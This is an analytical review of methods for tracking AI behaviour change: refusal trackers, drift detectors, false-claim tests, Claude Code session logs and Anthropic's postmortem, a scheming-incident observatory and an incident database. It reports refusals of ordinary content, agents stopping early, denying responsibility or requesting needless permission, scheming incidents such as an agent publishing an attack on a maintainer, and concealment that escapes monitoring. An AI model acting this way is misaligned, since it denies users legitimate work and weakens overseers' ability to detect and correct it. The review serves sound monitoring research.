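DeepSeek's refusal rate on topics sensitive in China is the most secure finding. It is more than six times GPT-4.1's, it is high in both languages, and DeepSeek's refusals hardly varied between rounds. However, researchers chose those 20 topics because they were known to be censored in China, so 31% is not DeepSeek's refusal rate on politics in general. The list also has no American counterpart. GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about US political figures, especially Joe Biden, but many of its refusals had little to do with politics.

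Dai and colleagues take GPT-5's lower overall refusal rate as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that it refuses less, but most of the difference from GPT-4.1 comes from refusals that cited the length of the text. These made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without them, GPT-4.1's rate falls to about 1.2% and GPT-5's to about 1.1%.

Whether to count refusals attributed to length depends on whether length was the real reason, and Dai and colleagues doubt that it was. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs on the grounds that it was too long, yet it repeated more than 380 longer texts. From August 15, 2025, they shortened texts refused for length to 19,000 characters, tried again, and counted only the refusals that remained. The change was sensible, but the figures from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

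### The shifts on Israel and abortion

Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on a topic called "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. Ceasefire negotiations over Gaza were receiving heavy news coverage at the time. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, as Texas legislators passed a bill allowing private lawsuits against people who distribute abortion medication. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion reached 30% about a week later.

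These percentages come from only about ten pages per topic, so the jump on Israel was probably from two pages to six. The rise in GPT-5's abortion refusals came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and the 30% for GPT-4.1 came from three.

If OpenAI had decided to be more careful about subjects in the news, that would explain both shifts, but there are other possible explanations. GPT-5 had been out for less than a month, and OpenAI may still have been adjusting it. Its replies on the abortion pages cited "detailed medical instructions or dosages", so the cause could have been a general rule about medical information, unrelated to Texas. The rise on Israel did not appear in GPT-5 or the moderation endpoint, though it might have if the company had adopted a new policy on the subject. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been testing a change on one model,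 but also accept that the patterns could come from chance or unrelated updates.

The timing is weak evidence, because Israel and abortion are in the news most weeks. Someone who searches 52 categories for the largest jump, and then searches for a news story to match it, will usually find one. Metaxa and Engler add that GPT-5's refusals on abortion returned to their earlier level after a week. That pattern fits a brief policy change, a faulty update or chance about equally well.

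Dai and colleagues sent several of the prompts to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each to check whether the abortion result was due to chance. The model explicitly refused to repeat the page "Abortion" 88 times and avoided it less directly the other 12 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the control, an unrelated page called "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although AI Watchman had not recorded a refusal for that page.

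The reruns are good evidence that GPT-4.1 was refusing these pages consistently in September. They are weaker evidence that refusals had increased, because nobody had sent the prompts 100 times in August. The earlier single readings help a little. If GPT-4.1 had always explicitly refused "Abortion" 88% of the time, the chance of seeing no such refusal in two consecutive earlier rounds would have been about 1.4%. For "Anti-abortion movements", the same calculation gives about 6%. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion "did likely increase", which seems right for GPT-4.1. They report no such reruns for Israel, so the evidence for that shift is much weaker.

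### Why each prompt needs 15 to 25 repeats

Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt 10% of the time. If a tracker sends the prompt once, there is a 90% chance that the model will not refuse. If it sends the prompt 20 times, there is an 88% chance of at least one refusal.

Comparing two periods takes more repeats than spotting a refusal. The standard sample-size formula gives about 20 repeats per period for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 50%. With 15 repeats, the rise has to be a little larger, and with 25 it can be a little smaller. So 15 to 25 repeats per period is a reasonable minimum for detecting large changes in the answers to a single prompt. Detecting a smaller rise, from 10% to 30%, takes about 62 per period.

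Suppose a model refuses a prompt 2 times out of 20 in May and 6 times out of 20 in June. The refusal rate has tripled, from 10% to 30%, but Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.24. This means that if nothing had changed and the 8 refusals had fallen at random among the 40 replies, a difference at least this large would still appear almost a quarter of the time. The June count would have to reach 9 for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

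A tracker that tests many categories has the same problem with false alarms as one that tests every hour. If it tests 52 categories at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it will average 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false signals per round. If the tests are independent, there is a 93% chance of at least one. AI Watchman follows five series (three for OpenAI and two for DeepSeek), so testing all 260 combinations of category and series at the same level would produce about 13 false signals per round. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a paper on monitoring machine-learning systems, warns that such false alarms lead to alarm fatigue.

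The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/52, or about 0.001. A category that started at 2 refusals in 20 would then have to reach 13 in 20 for the rise to count. It usually takes less work to treat a jump as a lead and check it by collecting new replies to the prompts involved, as Dai and colleagues did for abortion. The new replies test only one category, so they need no correction for the other 51. But the tracker has to compare them with repeated replies to the same prompts from before the jump, which it can only do if it collected them at the time.

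The obstacle to asking the same questions every week is cost. One round of AI Watchman used about 18.8 million input tokens and a similar number of output tokens. It cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Weekly rounds on all three models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and running every prompt 20 times per round would raise that to $224,000 to $286,000.

For the original price, the researchers could instead send about 156 texts 20 times each. They would lose most of the topics but could draw much firmer conclusions about the ones they kept. A mixed design might work best, in which they send all 3,121 texts once to find possible changes and send a small, fixed set of texts 20 times each round.

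### A monitor that tests models every day

AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* describes a commercial service that has tested models since August 2025. Every four hours it gives each model seven coding tasks, with seven attempts at each, and grades the code by running tests on it. Once a day it runs four long reasoning sessions and nine tasks that require the model to use tools such as a file system.

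The service takes the median score for each day and applies a Page-Hinkley detector. This is a form of cumulative-sum test, a method that *Change-Point Problems*, a bibliography of the field, traces to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. The detector adds up small shortfalls over many days, so that a lasting decline stands out from ordinary variation:

m(t) = m(t − 1) + [average(t) − x(t) − δ]

PH(t) = m(t) − (lowest value of m so far)

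Here x(t) is the median score on day t, average(t) is the mean of all daily medians up to that day, and m starts at 0. The tolerance δ is 0.01. While scores are stable, m tends to drift downwards and PH stays near zero. If scores fall and stay low, m climbs, and the detector raises an alarm when PH passes a threshold λ. The threshold is 0.30 for coding and reasoning and 0.50 for tool use, where PH also has to stay above it for three daily runs.

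The constants appear to be set for scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a model scores exactly 0.90 for 100 days and then drops to 0.84. Each day after the drop adds about 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05 to PH, slightly less as the average falls, and the alarm triggers on the seventh day. After a drop to 0.88, it would take about seven weeks. A lasting drop to 0.89 would never trigger it, because the 0.01 tolerance offsets the whole shortfall.

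On November 8, 2026, the service was testing 25 models, each with a separate detector for each of the three sets of tasks. All 75 detectors were armed, meaning they had at least ten days of data, and none had fired. This is reasonable evidence that no tested model had declined greatly and lastingly on those tasks since its detector last started. The detectors provide little evidence about small declines or performance on harder work. The top five models all scored 95 or 96 out of 100 in AI Stupid Level's ranking for the 30 days to early December, so a model could lose some ability on difficult problems without losing many points.

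The service runs an hourly test with two short tasks to detect sudden failures, and it raises an alarm after a statistically significant fall of at least 12 points. In a trial on past data, the test caught all 22 artificial drops with a median delay of four hours, though drops that large, from 100 to 50, should be easy to catch.

AI Stupid Level's *Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026) reports that over 73 days, the service's main detector raised 7 alarms that no other evidence supported, or about one per 190 model-days. With 25 models, that rate would produce roughly one such alarm a week. The service rightly avoids calling these alarms false, since a model can change without leaving other evidence. It found no confirmed decline in the period, so it could not estimate how many real declines the detector would miss.

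The tests also change, and AI Stupid Level then restarts the affected detectors so that a harder test doesn't look like a worse model. In September 2026 it retracted 492 of its drift incidents because of a fault in its measurements. It also marks change points from before September 13 as coming from a series that mixed different sets of tasks. Because the sets are scored on different scales, a change in the mixture could look like a change in the model.

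AI Stupid Level deserves credit for publishing the retractions, but its grading is harder to check because it keeps its tasks secret. It does this because it believes that providers optimised for the tasks when they were public. Narayanan and Kapoor could find the fault in the 2023 prime-number test because Chen and colleagues had released all of their prompts and replies. AI Stupid Level lets customers run the tasks with their own API keys, which partly makes up for the secrecy. It also sells a service that routes requests to whichever model scores best, so it benefits commercially if people believe that models change often.

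Its records show some changes that would not appear in a score alone. On August 12, 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro began giving answers that were about twice as long and 72% slower, under the same name. Such a change can double a customer's bill without changing the share of correct answers.

### NewsGuard's false-claims test

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests how chatbots respond to false stories in the news. Its researchers pick ten false claims from the company's database and ask the leading chatbots about them. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, the latest overall rate in its public summaries. NewsGuard ran the test again in May with 11 chatbots and ten claims.

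The company's most quoted figure is from August 2025. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. The share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to 0% over the same year, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which reproduces NewsGuard's text. The last three rows below follow from those figures.

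| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating it | 51% | 65% |
| False claims as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |
| False claims plus refusals | 49% | 35% |

Chatbots became more likely both to repeat a false claim and to answer without repeating it, because they had stopped refusing to answer. The last row shows an improvement. NewsGuard has used that measure itself. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), its audit in seven languages, counts both refusals and false answers as failures. A refusal does less harm than a false answer but leaves the user without an answer, so neither measure is obviously right. A tracker should publish all three outcomes and keep to one headline measure.

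Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to AI companies' decisions to let chatbots answer more questions and to let them search the web. Both decisions made the chatbots more useful for some prompts but also led them to spread more misinformation.

Every claim in NewsGuard's test is false, so a chatbot that rejected every claim would get a perfect score. Narayanan and Kapoor found the same fault in a test made up only of prime numbers. Adding true but surprising news stories to NewsGuard's test would fix it. NewsGuard also chooses claims that are already spreading and that people are likely to get wrong, so the 35% is not the error rate for ordinary questions about the news.

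NewsGuard also changes the claims to keep up with the news. That makes sense, since chatbots can learn the answers to old claims from published fact-checks, but a higher rate may then only reflect harder claims. Running a few old claims alongside the new ones would help to show whether the claims had become harder or the chatbots had become worse.

NewsGuard's staff maintain the database and design the test, so a reader who disagrees with their judgement of a claim has to give the score less weight too. The scores for individual chatbots are also based on few replies. The Decoder lists Claude at 10% and Gemini at 16.67% in August 2025, which would be 3 and 5 false answers out of 30, a difference far too small to rank them.

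Two tests from the same week in August 2026 show how much results depend on the choice of claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard using 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had actually shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that six chatbots handled the questions better than four search engines did.

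Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about AI-generated images, wars and quarrels in the royal family. Several chatbots repeated misinformation, sometimes even after Full Fact had published a correction. Chatbots may recognise propaganda from well-known state sources more easily than a fake picture of a celebrity. If so, both results could be accurate for the claims they tested.

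## Evidence from users' logs and posts

A tracker that repeats fixed questions finds only the problems those questions cover. People who use a model for work put it into situations nobody thought to test, and some of them keep or publish a record. A saved log shows everything one team did with the model, but nothing about other teams. Public posts come from thousands of people, but each person chose what to show.

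### Laurenzo's session logs

Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that reads, writes and runs code on the user's computer. It saves a log of each session there, and one team used these logs to study how the agent's behaviour had changed.

On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint in Claude Code's public GitHub repository. *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* gives its title as "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". Laurenzo posted under a username, but PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that she had linked to the same account on LinkedIn three weeks earlier.

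The complaint is issue 42796. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits Ben Vanik with the data analysis. The analysis covers 6,852 session files from January to March 2026, which contain 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file) and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning.

| Measure in Laurenzo's issue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 (January 30 to February 12) | 2.0 |
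| Estimated length of a reasoning block | 2,200 characters (January 30 to February 8) | 720 in late February, 560 in early March |
| Interventions by a script that catches bad stops | 0 (before March 8) | About 10 a day (rest of March) |

The script intervened when Claude stopped too early, denied responsibility for a problem or asked for permission it didn't need. The number of interventions would also rise if the team ran more sessions. Files read per edit is a ratio, so it doesn't have that weakness, and it is probably the best of the three measures. An agent that reads less code before editing it is more likely to break something.

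The reasoning figures need more care because the later logs don't include the reasoning text. Until March 4, every reasoning block had its text. Anthropic then began leaving it out, and by March 12 no blocks had it. Each block also carries a signature, an encrypted string that gets longer as the reasoning does. In 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature, the correlation between the two lengths was 0.971, so signature length accounts for about 94% of the variation in text length. Signature length can therefore be used to estimate how long the hidden reasoning was.

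The largest fall, from 2,200 characters to 720, came in February, when the reasoning text was still visible and the team could check the estimate against it. But that text may not have been the model's full reasoning, because Anthropic's API returns a summary, as McCanna points out in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*. Shorter reasoning is also not necessarily worse.

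The logs cover 6,852 sessions, so chance is unlikely to explain changes this large in the team's own work. But they are a narrow sample of Claude Code's users, because they come from a single team with an unusually demanding project. The team was building a compiler for AI models and ran more than 50 agent sessions at once. Laurenzo called this a "very consistent, high complexity work environment", but if the work did change between January and March, that could explain some of the difference.

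### Anthropic's first reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied under the issue that the analysis had probably misread part of the data. He said that the model was still reasoning as before and that Anthropic had only stopped displaying the full text (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*).

Cherny confirmed two other changes. In early February, Claude Opus 4.6 introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model vary how much it reasons about each task. In early March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons, to medium. Cherny suggested raising the effort setting again. According to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary on the case, Laurenzo answered that her team had been using the maximum setting for some time and it had not helped. Anthropic closed the issue as completed.

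Cherny was right that an empty block in a log does not show that the model did no reasoning. His point applies to the March data, but it does not explain the February fall, which happened before Anthropic hid any reasoning.

Cherny later gave a different account on the forum Hacker News, posting as bcherny. According to *The Claude Code Nerf*, Cherny conceded that adaptive thinking had given some turns no reasoning, and recommended turning the feature off. Another commenter asked why Anthropic had not said this under the GitHub issue. Some users told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that they felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

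### What the postmortem confirmed

On April 23, Anthropic published a postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
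| Instruction to write shorter replies | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was much faster and gave slightly worse results. Most users kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

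The bug came from a change meant to save money. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, including the reasons for its earlier edits. This is cheap while Anthropic's servers hold a cached copy of the conversation, but that copy is gone after an hour without activity. Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once at that point. Instead, the program kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also prevented later requests from using the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits sooner.

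The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Laurenzo was right that Claude Code had got worse, and right to look at reasoning, since the first change reduced it and the second discarded it. But she wrote that "Claude has regressed", when the model itself had not changed. Willison (2026) made the same distinction in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post about the postmortem, which said that the complaints had a real basis but the faults were in the software around the models.

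The dates fit her account less well, because her issue blamed the February updates and all three of Anthropic's causes came later. The first should not have affected her team at all if it was already using maximum effort in early March. The second could have affected only the last few days of her March data, and only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour. The third began two weeks after she filed the issue. Many people thought the postmortem vindicated her, but it therefore explains very little of what her logs recorded.

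Adaptive thinking is the most obvious possible cause of the rest. It launched on February 9, just as the baseline for reasoning length ended, and Cherny had conceded that it sometimes failed, but Anthropic does not list it among the three causes. Opus 4.6 is another possibility. Anthropic released it in Claude Code in February and the baseline starts on January 30, so at least the first sessions must have used an older model. Rerunning some of the January tasks with adaptive thinking on and then off would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

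She also noted in her issue that the decline coincided with the hiding of the model's reasoning. The share of reasoning blocks that were hidden passed 50% on March 8, the day of a separate report that quality had fallen. But Anthropic had lowered the default effort on March 4, the day before it began hiding the text. Because users experienced both changes in the same week, the dates alone cannot show which one affected quality. Anthropic describes hiding the reasoning as a change to the display.

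Others made stronger accusations than Laurenzo did. Nolan reports speculation, some of it from competitors, that Anthropic was deliberately making the model worse because it was short of computing power. Anthropic replied in the postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models. But it deliberately traded some quality for speed and lower use when it lowered the default, so whether the denial is true depends on what counts as degrading a model.

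*The Claude Code Nerf* says none of the changes appeared in any release notes. Anthropic disputes this, at least for the effort setting. A spokesperson said the change was in the changelog, and Cherny said Anthropic had told users about it in a pop-up. Many users said they had missed it.

### Why a test of the API would have missed it

All three faults came from Claude Code, and Anthropic says that its API was not affected. A tracker that tested only the API, even every hour throughout March and April, would have correctly reported that the served model was the same. Claude Code sends an effort level with each request, so a tracker that sent its own value would not have noticed the new default. Claude Code also sent the instruction to delete old reasoning and supplied the system prompt.

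Testing Claude Code itself would have been better but might still have missed the problem. *The Claude Code Nerf* notes that Marginlab's daily benchmark of Claude Code showed a normal status around the time of Laurenzo's issue. A benchmark that starts a new session for each task would never trigger a bug that appeared only after an hour of inactivity.

Small declines are also hard to detect from a pass rate. Suppose Claude Code solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks and a change lowers that to 57%. A tracker would need to run about 4,200 tasks before the change and 4,200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At 50 tasks a day, each set would take 12 weeks to run, but the instruction to give shorter replies was in place for only four days.

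A pass rate can also stay the same while the work becomes more frustrating. A benchmark counts a task as a success even if the agent made a mistake and recovered, but a user who had to interrupt the agent twice would be frustrated despite the successful result. Laurenzo's measures covered the steps within a task, where her team saw the largest changes.

Anthropic's own staff also had trouble diagnosing the bug, because they often used a different build of Claude Code from the public one and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. They took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic had been looking into complaints since early March, but at first could not tell them from normal variation in user feedback.

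In November 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why users kept saying that Claude had become less intelligent. Amodei replied that people complain about this constantly and that the models mostly do not change. A tracker's count of complaints therefore needs to be compared with the number in an ordinary month.

Detailed logs are more useful than a count of complaints because they are dated and can be reanalysed. Anthropic thanked users who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. But few products allow such analysis. *The Claude Code Nerf* points out that ChatGPT and the coding tool Cursor keep session data on the company's servers, while Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex command-line tool store it on the user's computer.

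### How the Loss of Control Observatory counts incidents

The Loss of Control Observatory uses public posts instead of private logs. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method and first results.

They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the developer or deployer intended. Their count is much broader because it also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only misaligned or only covert, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction can be counted.

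The Observatory collects evidence from X in four steps:

1. A program searches for posts that mention AI together with either a word associated with scheming or an expression of shock or fear. The post must also contain an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. Between October 12, 2025, and March 12, 2026, the search found 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. This left 183,420.
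3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each remaining post and its images and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. It is told to choose the lower score when unsure. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
4. The researchers remove duplicates. Software groups posts with similar descriptions, then merges groups that involve the same product and type of action within 60 days. The researchers checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand. This left 698 incidents.

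The paper's abstract calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", which overstates what the second step established. Each post had an image or a link, and a cheap model had classified the post as possibly relevant.

A score of 5 means that the post contains clear evidence and that scheming-related behaviour is a more likely explanation than an ordinary error. The evidence can still be partial or raise doubts about credibility, or the behaviour can be minor. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. If the researchers had set the threshold at 6, they would have reported 182 incidents, and at 7 they would have reported 30.

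To check the grading, two human experts scored 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Opus 4.6 and their consensus, the highest of nine models. Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent when it graded the same post again.

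That is a good result, but 52 posts are too few to show how many of the 698 incidents are mistakes. Only 895 of the posts that reached Opus 4.6, about 0.5%, scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave such a score to 0.2% of the unsuitable posts, it would let through about 365 of them, or two-fifths of the 895. Measuring an error rate that low would take thousands of posts. It would take less work for human experts to grade a random sample of the 698 incidents without seeing the model's scores.

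### What a 4.9-fold rise could mean

The Observatory found 65 incidents in its first 32 days, from October 12 to November 12, and 319 in its last 32, from February 9 to March 12. This 4.9-fold rise took the daily average from 2.0 to 10.0. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that a rise this large would almost never happen by chance if the underlying rate of reports had stayed the same.

They also checked whether people were just talking more about the subject. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number that combined a mention of AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. The number of incidents grew much faster than either, rising from 0.21% to 0.61% of the screened posts.

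This comparison makes it unlikely that the rise is due to a general increase in discussion. It does not adjust for an increase in use, because the number of posts about AI is a poor measure of how much work people give to AI agents. A developer who starts running agents all day may post no more often than before but will have many more chances to see something go wrong.

To get a rate, the Observatory would need a denominator, the total number of sessions in which an incident could have happened. Three quantities determine the number it records:

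recorded incidents = sessions × incidents per session × share of incidents recorded

The share of incidents recorded depends on how many users notice an incident and post about it, and on how many of those posts pass the filters. If recorded incidents rose 4.9-fold, the fold change in incidents per session is 4.9 divided by the product of the fold changes in the number of sessions and the share recorded.

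| Change in sessions | Change in share recorded | Incidents per session |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9-fold | None | No change |
| Doubled | None | 2.45 times as many |
| Doubled | 1.5-fold | 1.6 times as many |
| 7-fold | None | 30% fewer |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to the truth. Nolan cites one rough sign of growth, Anthropic's annualised revenue, which rose about 3.3-fold from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April 2026. If the number of agent sessions had grown at the same pace and the share of incidents recorded had stayed constant, incidents per session would have risen about 1.5-fold. But revenue is a weak substitute for sessions because it covers one company, depends on prices, and comes from a somewhat different period.

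The incident rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Agents released in early 2026 could work for longer without supervision than earlier ones. If a typical session came to include three times as many actions, incidents per session could triple while incidents per action stayed the same. A user deciding whether to leave an agent alone for an afternoon would want the rate per session, while a researcher studying whether models have become more inclined to misbehave would want the rate per action.

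Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say the rise could reflect a greater tendency to scheme, more use of agents, or changes in what people report, and that their method cannot provide a denominator. They also list nine model and software releases from the period that could have increased both use and capability, including Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-source agent framework OpenClaw.

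### The July 2026 count

The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and a total of 1,664 by August 9, according to the technology site IT之家 in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). By comparison, the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, added 148 incidents from May to July, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

Headlines focused on the near doubling from June to July, which is far too large to be chance if the incidents are independent. But June was a low month. July's average of 9.9 incidents a day almost matches the 10.0 a day that the Observatory recorded between February 9 and March 12. The rate had fallen by about half and then recovered, so a reader who knows only the 4.9-fold rise and the near doubling in July would wrongly assume a continuous climb.

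The Observatory reported a record 338 incidents in the 30 days to August 7, or 11.3 a day, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. If the March peak also covered 30 days, it totaled about 315 incidents, 23 fewer than the new record. The standard error of the difference between two such counts is roughly √(338 + 315), or 26, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

Summaries of the July figures often overstated the evidence. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes systems that "escaped user control, lied, ignored instructions, or acted harmfully". The Observatory's definition requires only clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the Observatory also said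 that most of the incidents had caused no significant harm. The article reports that a growing proportion involved more severe deception or misalignment. That trend might be more informative than the total, if severity was graded the same way throughout.

### Hoaxes and missing context

Anyone can fake a screenshot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instruct the grading model to reject jokes, memes, scams and promotional posts, and to judge whether the evidence is plausible. This should remove careless fakes, but a skilled hoaxer would make a screenshot plausible enough to pass. Links to shared conversations are much better evidence, because the company's website displays the exchange and users cannot edit it. The researchers want to prioritize such links in future. Screenshots will still be necessary for coding agents, which often run outside any chatbot website.

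They accept that some hoaxes probably remain in their data, and compare it with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients can report suspected side effects of medicines. Nobody can guarantee that each report is accurate, but a cluster of similar ones can still alert the regulator to a problem. The comparison is fair for finding leads but offers less support for a trend, since a viral story could inspire imitations. Hoaxes could explain the 4.9-fold rise only if they had grown much faster than genuine reports, and there is no evidence that they did.

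A genuine transcript can also mislead if it leaves out an earlier instruction or if the user misunderstood the result. The grading model is supposed to mark down posts with unclear context and treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, but it has access only to what the post shows.

Outside evidence sometimes supplies the missing information. In the only incident to score 8, an agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer of a software library, who had rejected its code. The maintainer wrote about the incident, and the agent's owner released its system prompt, which contained no explicit instruction to behave that way. Few of the other 697 incidents are probably as well documented.

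Even with full context, it can be hard to distinguish a misaligned goal from incompetence. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood the request. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that mistakes like this could explain the more severe harms in their data, and that they cannot conclusively attribute those harms to strategic scheming. They also advise extra caution where the main evidence is the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

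### Software developers and unnoticed incidents

Most of the incidents recorded in 2026 came from software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye. Developers are overrepresented on X, and they were early users of agents that can change files and run programs. The 698 incidents therefore provide plenty of evidence about coding agents but little about chatbots in schools or hospitals. A rush of developers to new coding agents would also push the trend upward, even if nothing changed for anyone else.

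Shaffer Shane and colleagues propose adding Reddit and GitHub as sources. Reddit might bring in a wider range of users, but GitHub would mostly add more developers. If the Observatory adds sources, it should keep publishing a separate count for X, or the additional reports will look like a rise in incidents.

Many incidents are never posted online. A user has to notice the behaviour, see that it matters and be willing to post it, and many employees cannot share their work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the true rate across all AI use is "almost certainly higher" than their data suggests. The total number of incidents is very likely higher, since only a small fraction of users post transcripts on X. But some of the 698 incidents in their data may be hoaxes or errors, so that figure is not a minimum.

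Unnoticed incidents are a particular problem when tracking covert behaviour. If a model conceals something successfully, the user has nothing to post, so the Observatory mostly records failed concealment. Its count could fall because models became more honest or because they got better at hiding what they did. The researchers suggest watching for more sophisticated deception as an early warning, before users can no longer detect it.

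Developers could reduce the uncertainty with their own records. They know how many sessions take place, and some run automated monitors that examine conversations whether or not the user complains. Even a monthly total of agent sessions from each large company would let the Observatory turn its counts into approximate rates of reported incidents. A random sample of sessions, checked by independent reviewers, would be more informative because it would include incidents that nobody had noticed.

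## Incident databases built from news and public records

The Loss of Control Observatory depends on users who notice something odd and post about it. But AI systems also harm people who never used them, and those cases usually become public through newspapers, courts and regulators. In 2024, for instance, police in Florida reportedly arrested a crab fisherman because facial recognition software had matched him to the wrong person.

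The AI Incident Database collects cases like this. Sean McGregor, an AI researcher, began work on it in late 2018. He wanted AI developers to have a record like the one in aviation, where airlines and regulators archive and analyse accidents so that the whole industry can learn from each one. The database's editors work from published sources, mostly news stories, and do not investigate the events themselves.

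### How a source becomes a record

The database distinguishes between reports and incidents. A report is a source, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' short account of one event, with a number, a title and a date. When a new report arrives, the editors check whether the database already has an incident for that event, and if so they attach the report to it. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator opens an inquiry into it months later, the database still lists one incident.

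Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions to ask before they create an incident:

1. Is there a specific event? A general risk or trend is not enough.
2. Can the editor identify an AI system? The exact model may be unknown, but a source has to establish that AI was involved.
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
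4. Did someone or something suffer harm, or come close to it?
5. Is the evidence adequate? At least one source has to support the essential facts.

For the third question, editors use a but-for test, asking whether this specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system does not have to be the main cause. If a company collects employees' data to train an AI model and leaks it through carelessness with passwords, the event fails the test because the AI did not contribute to the leak.

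Whether an event is included can depend on how narrowly the editor describes the harm. In April 2026, scammers reportedly used AI-generated images of a family's missing dog to request a fraudulent vet payment. They could not easily have made those images without AI, but they might have tried the same fraud with a crudely edited photo. An editor who defines the harm as deception with those images will include the event, while one who defines it as attempted fraud might not. This choice affects the totals because scams and impersonation were the largest group in the database's May to July 2026 batch, with 27 of the 148 new records.

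Near harm means the AI system helped start a chain of events that could easily have caused harm, but something outside the system prevented the harm. A safeguard that works as designed does not count as an outside intervention. The pairs below, adapted from the guide, show which cases the editors count as near harm.

| Normally left out | Included |
|---|---|
| A lawyer spots an invented citation in a private draft | The lawyer files the draft in court |
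| A robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | A nearby worker has to cut the robot's power |
| Thousands of users cannot reach a chatbot | An outage interrupts emergency care |
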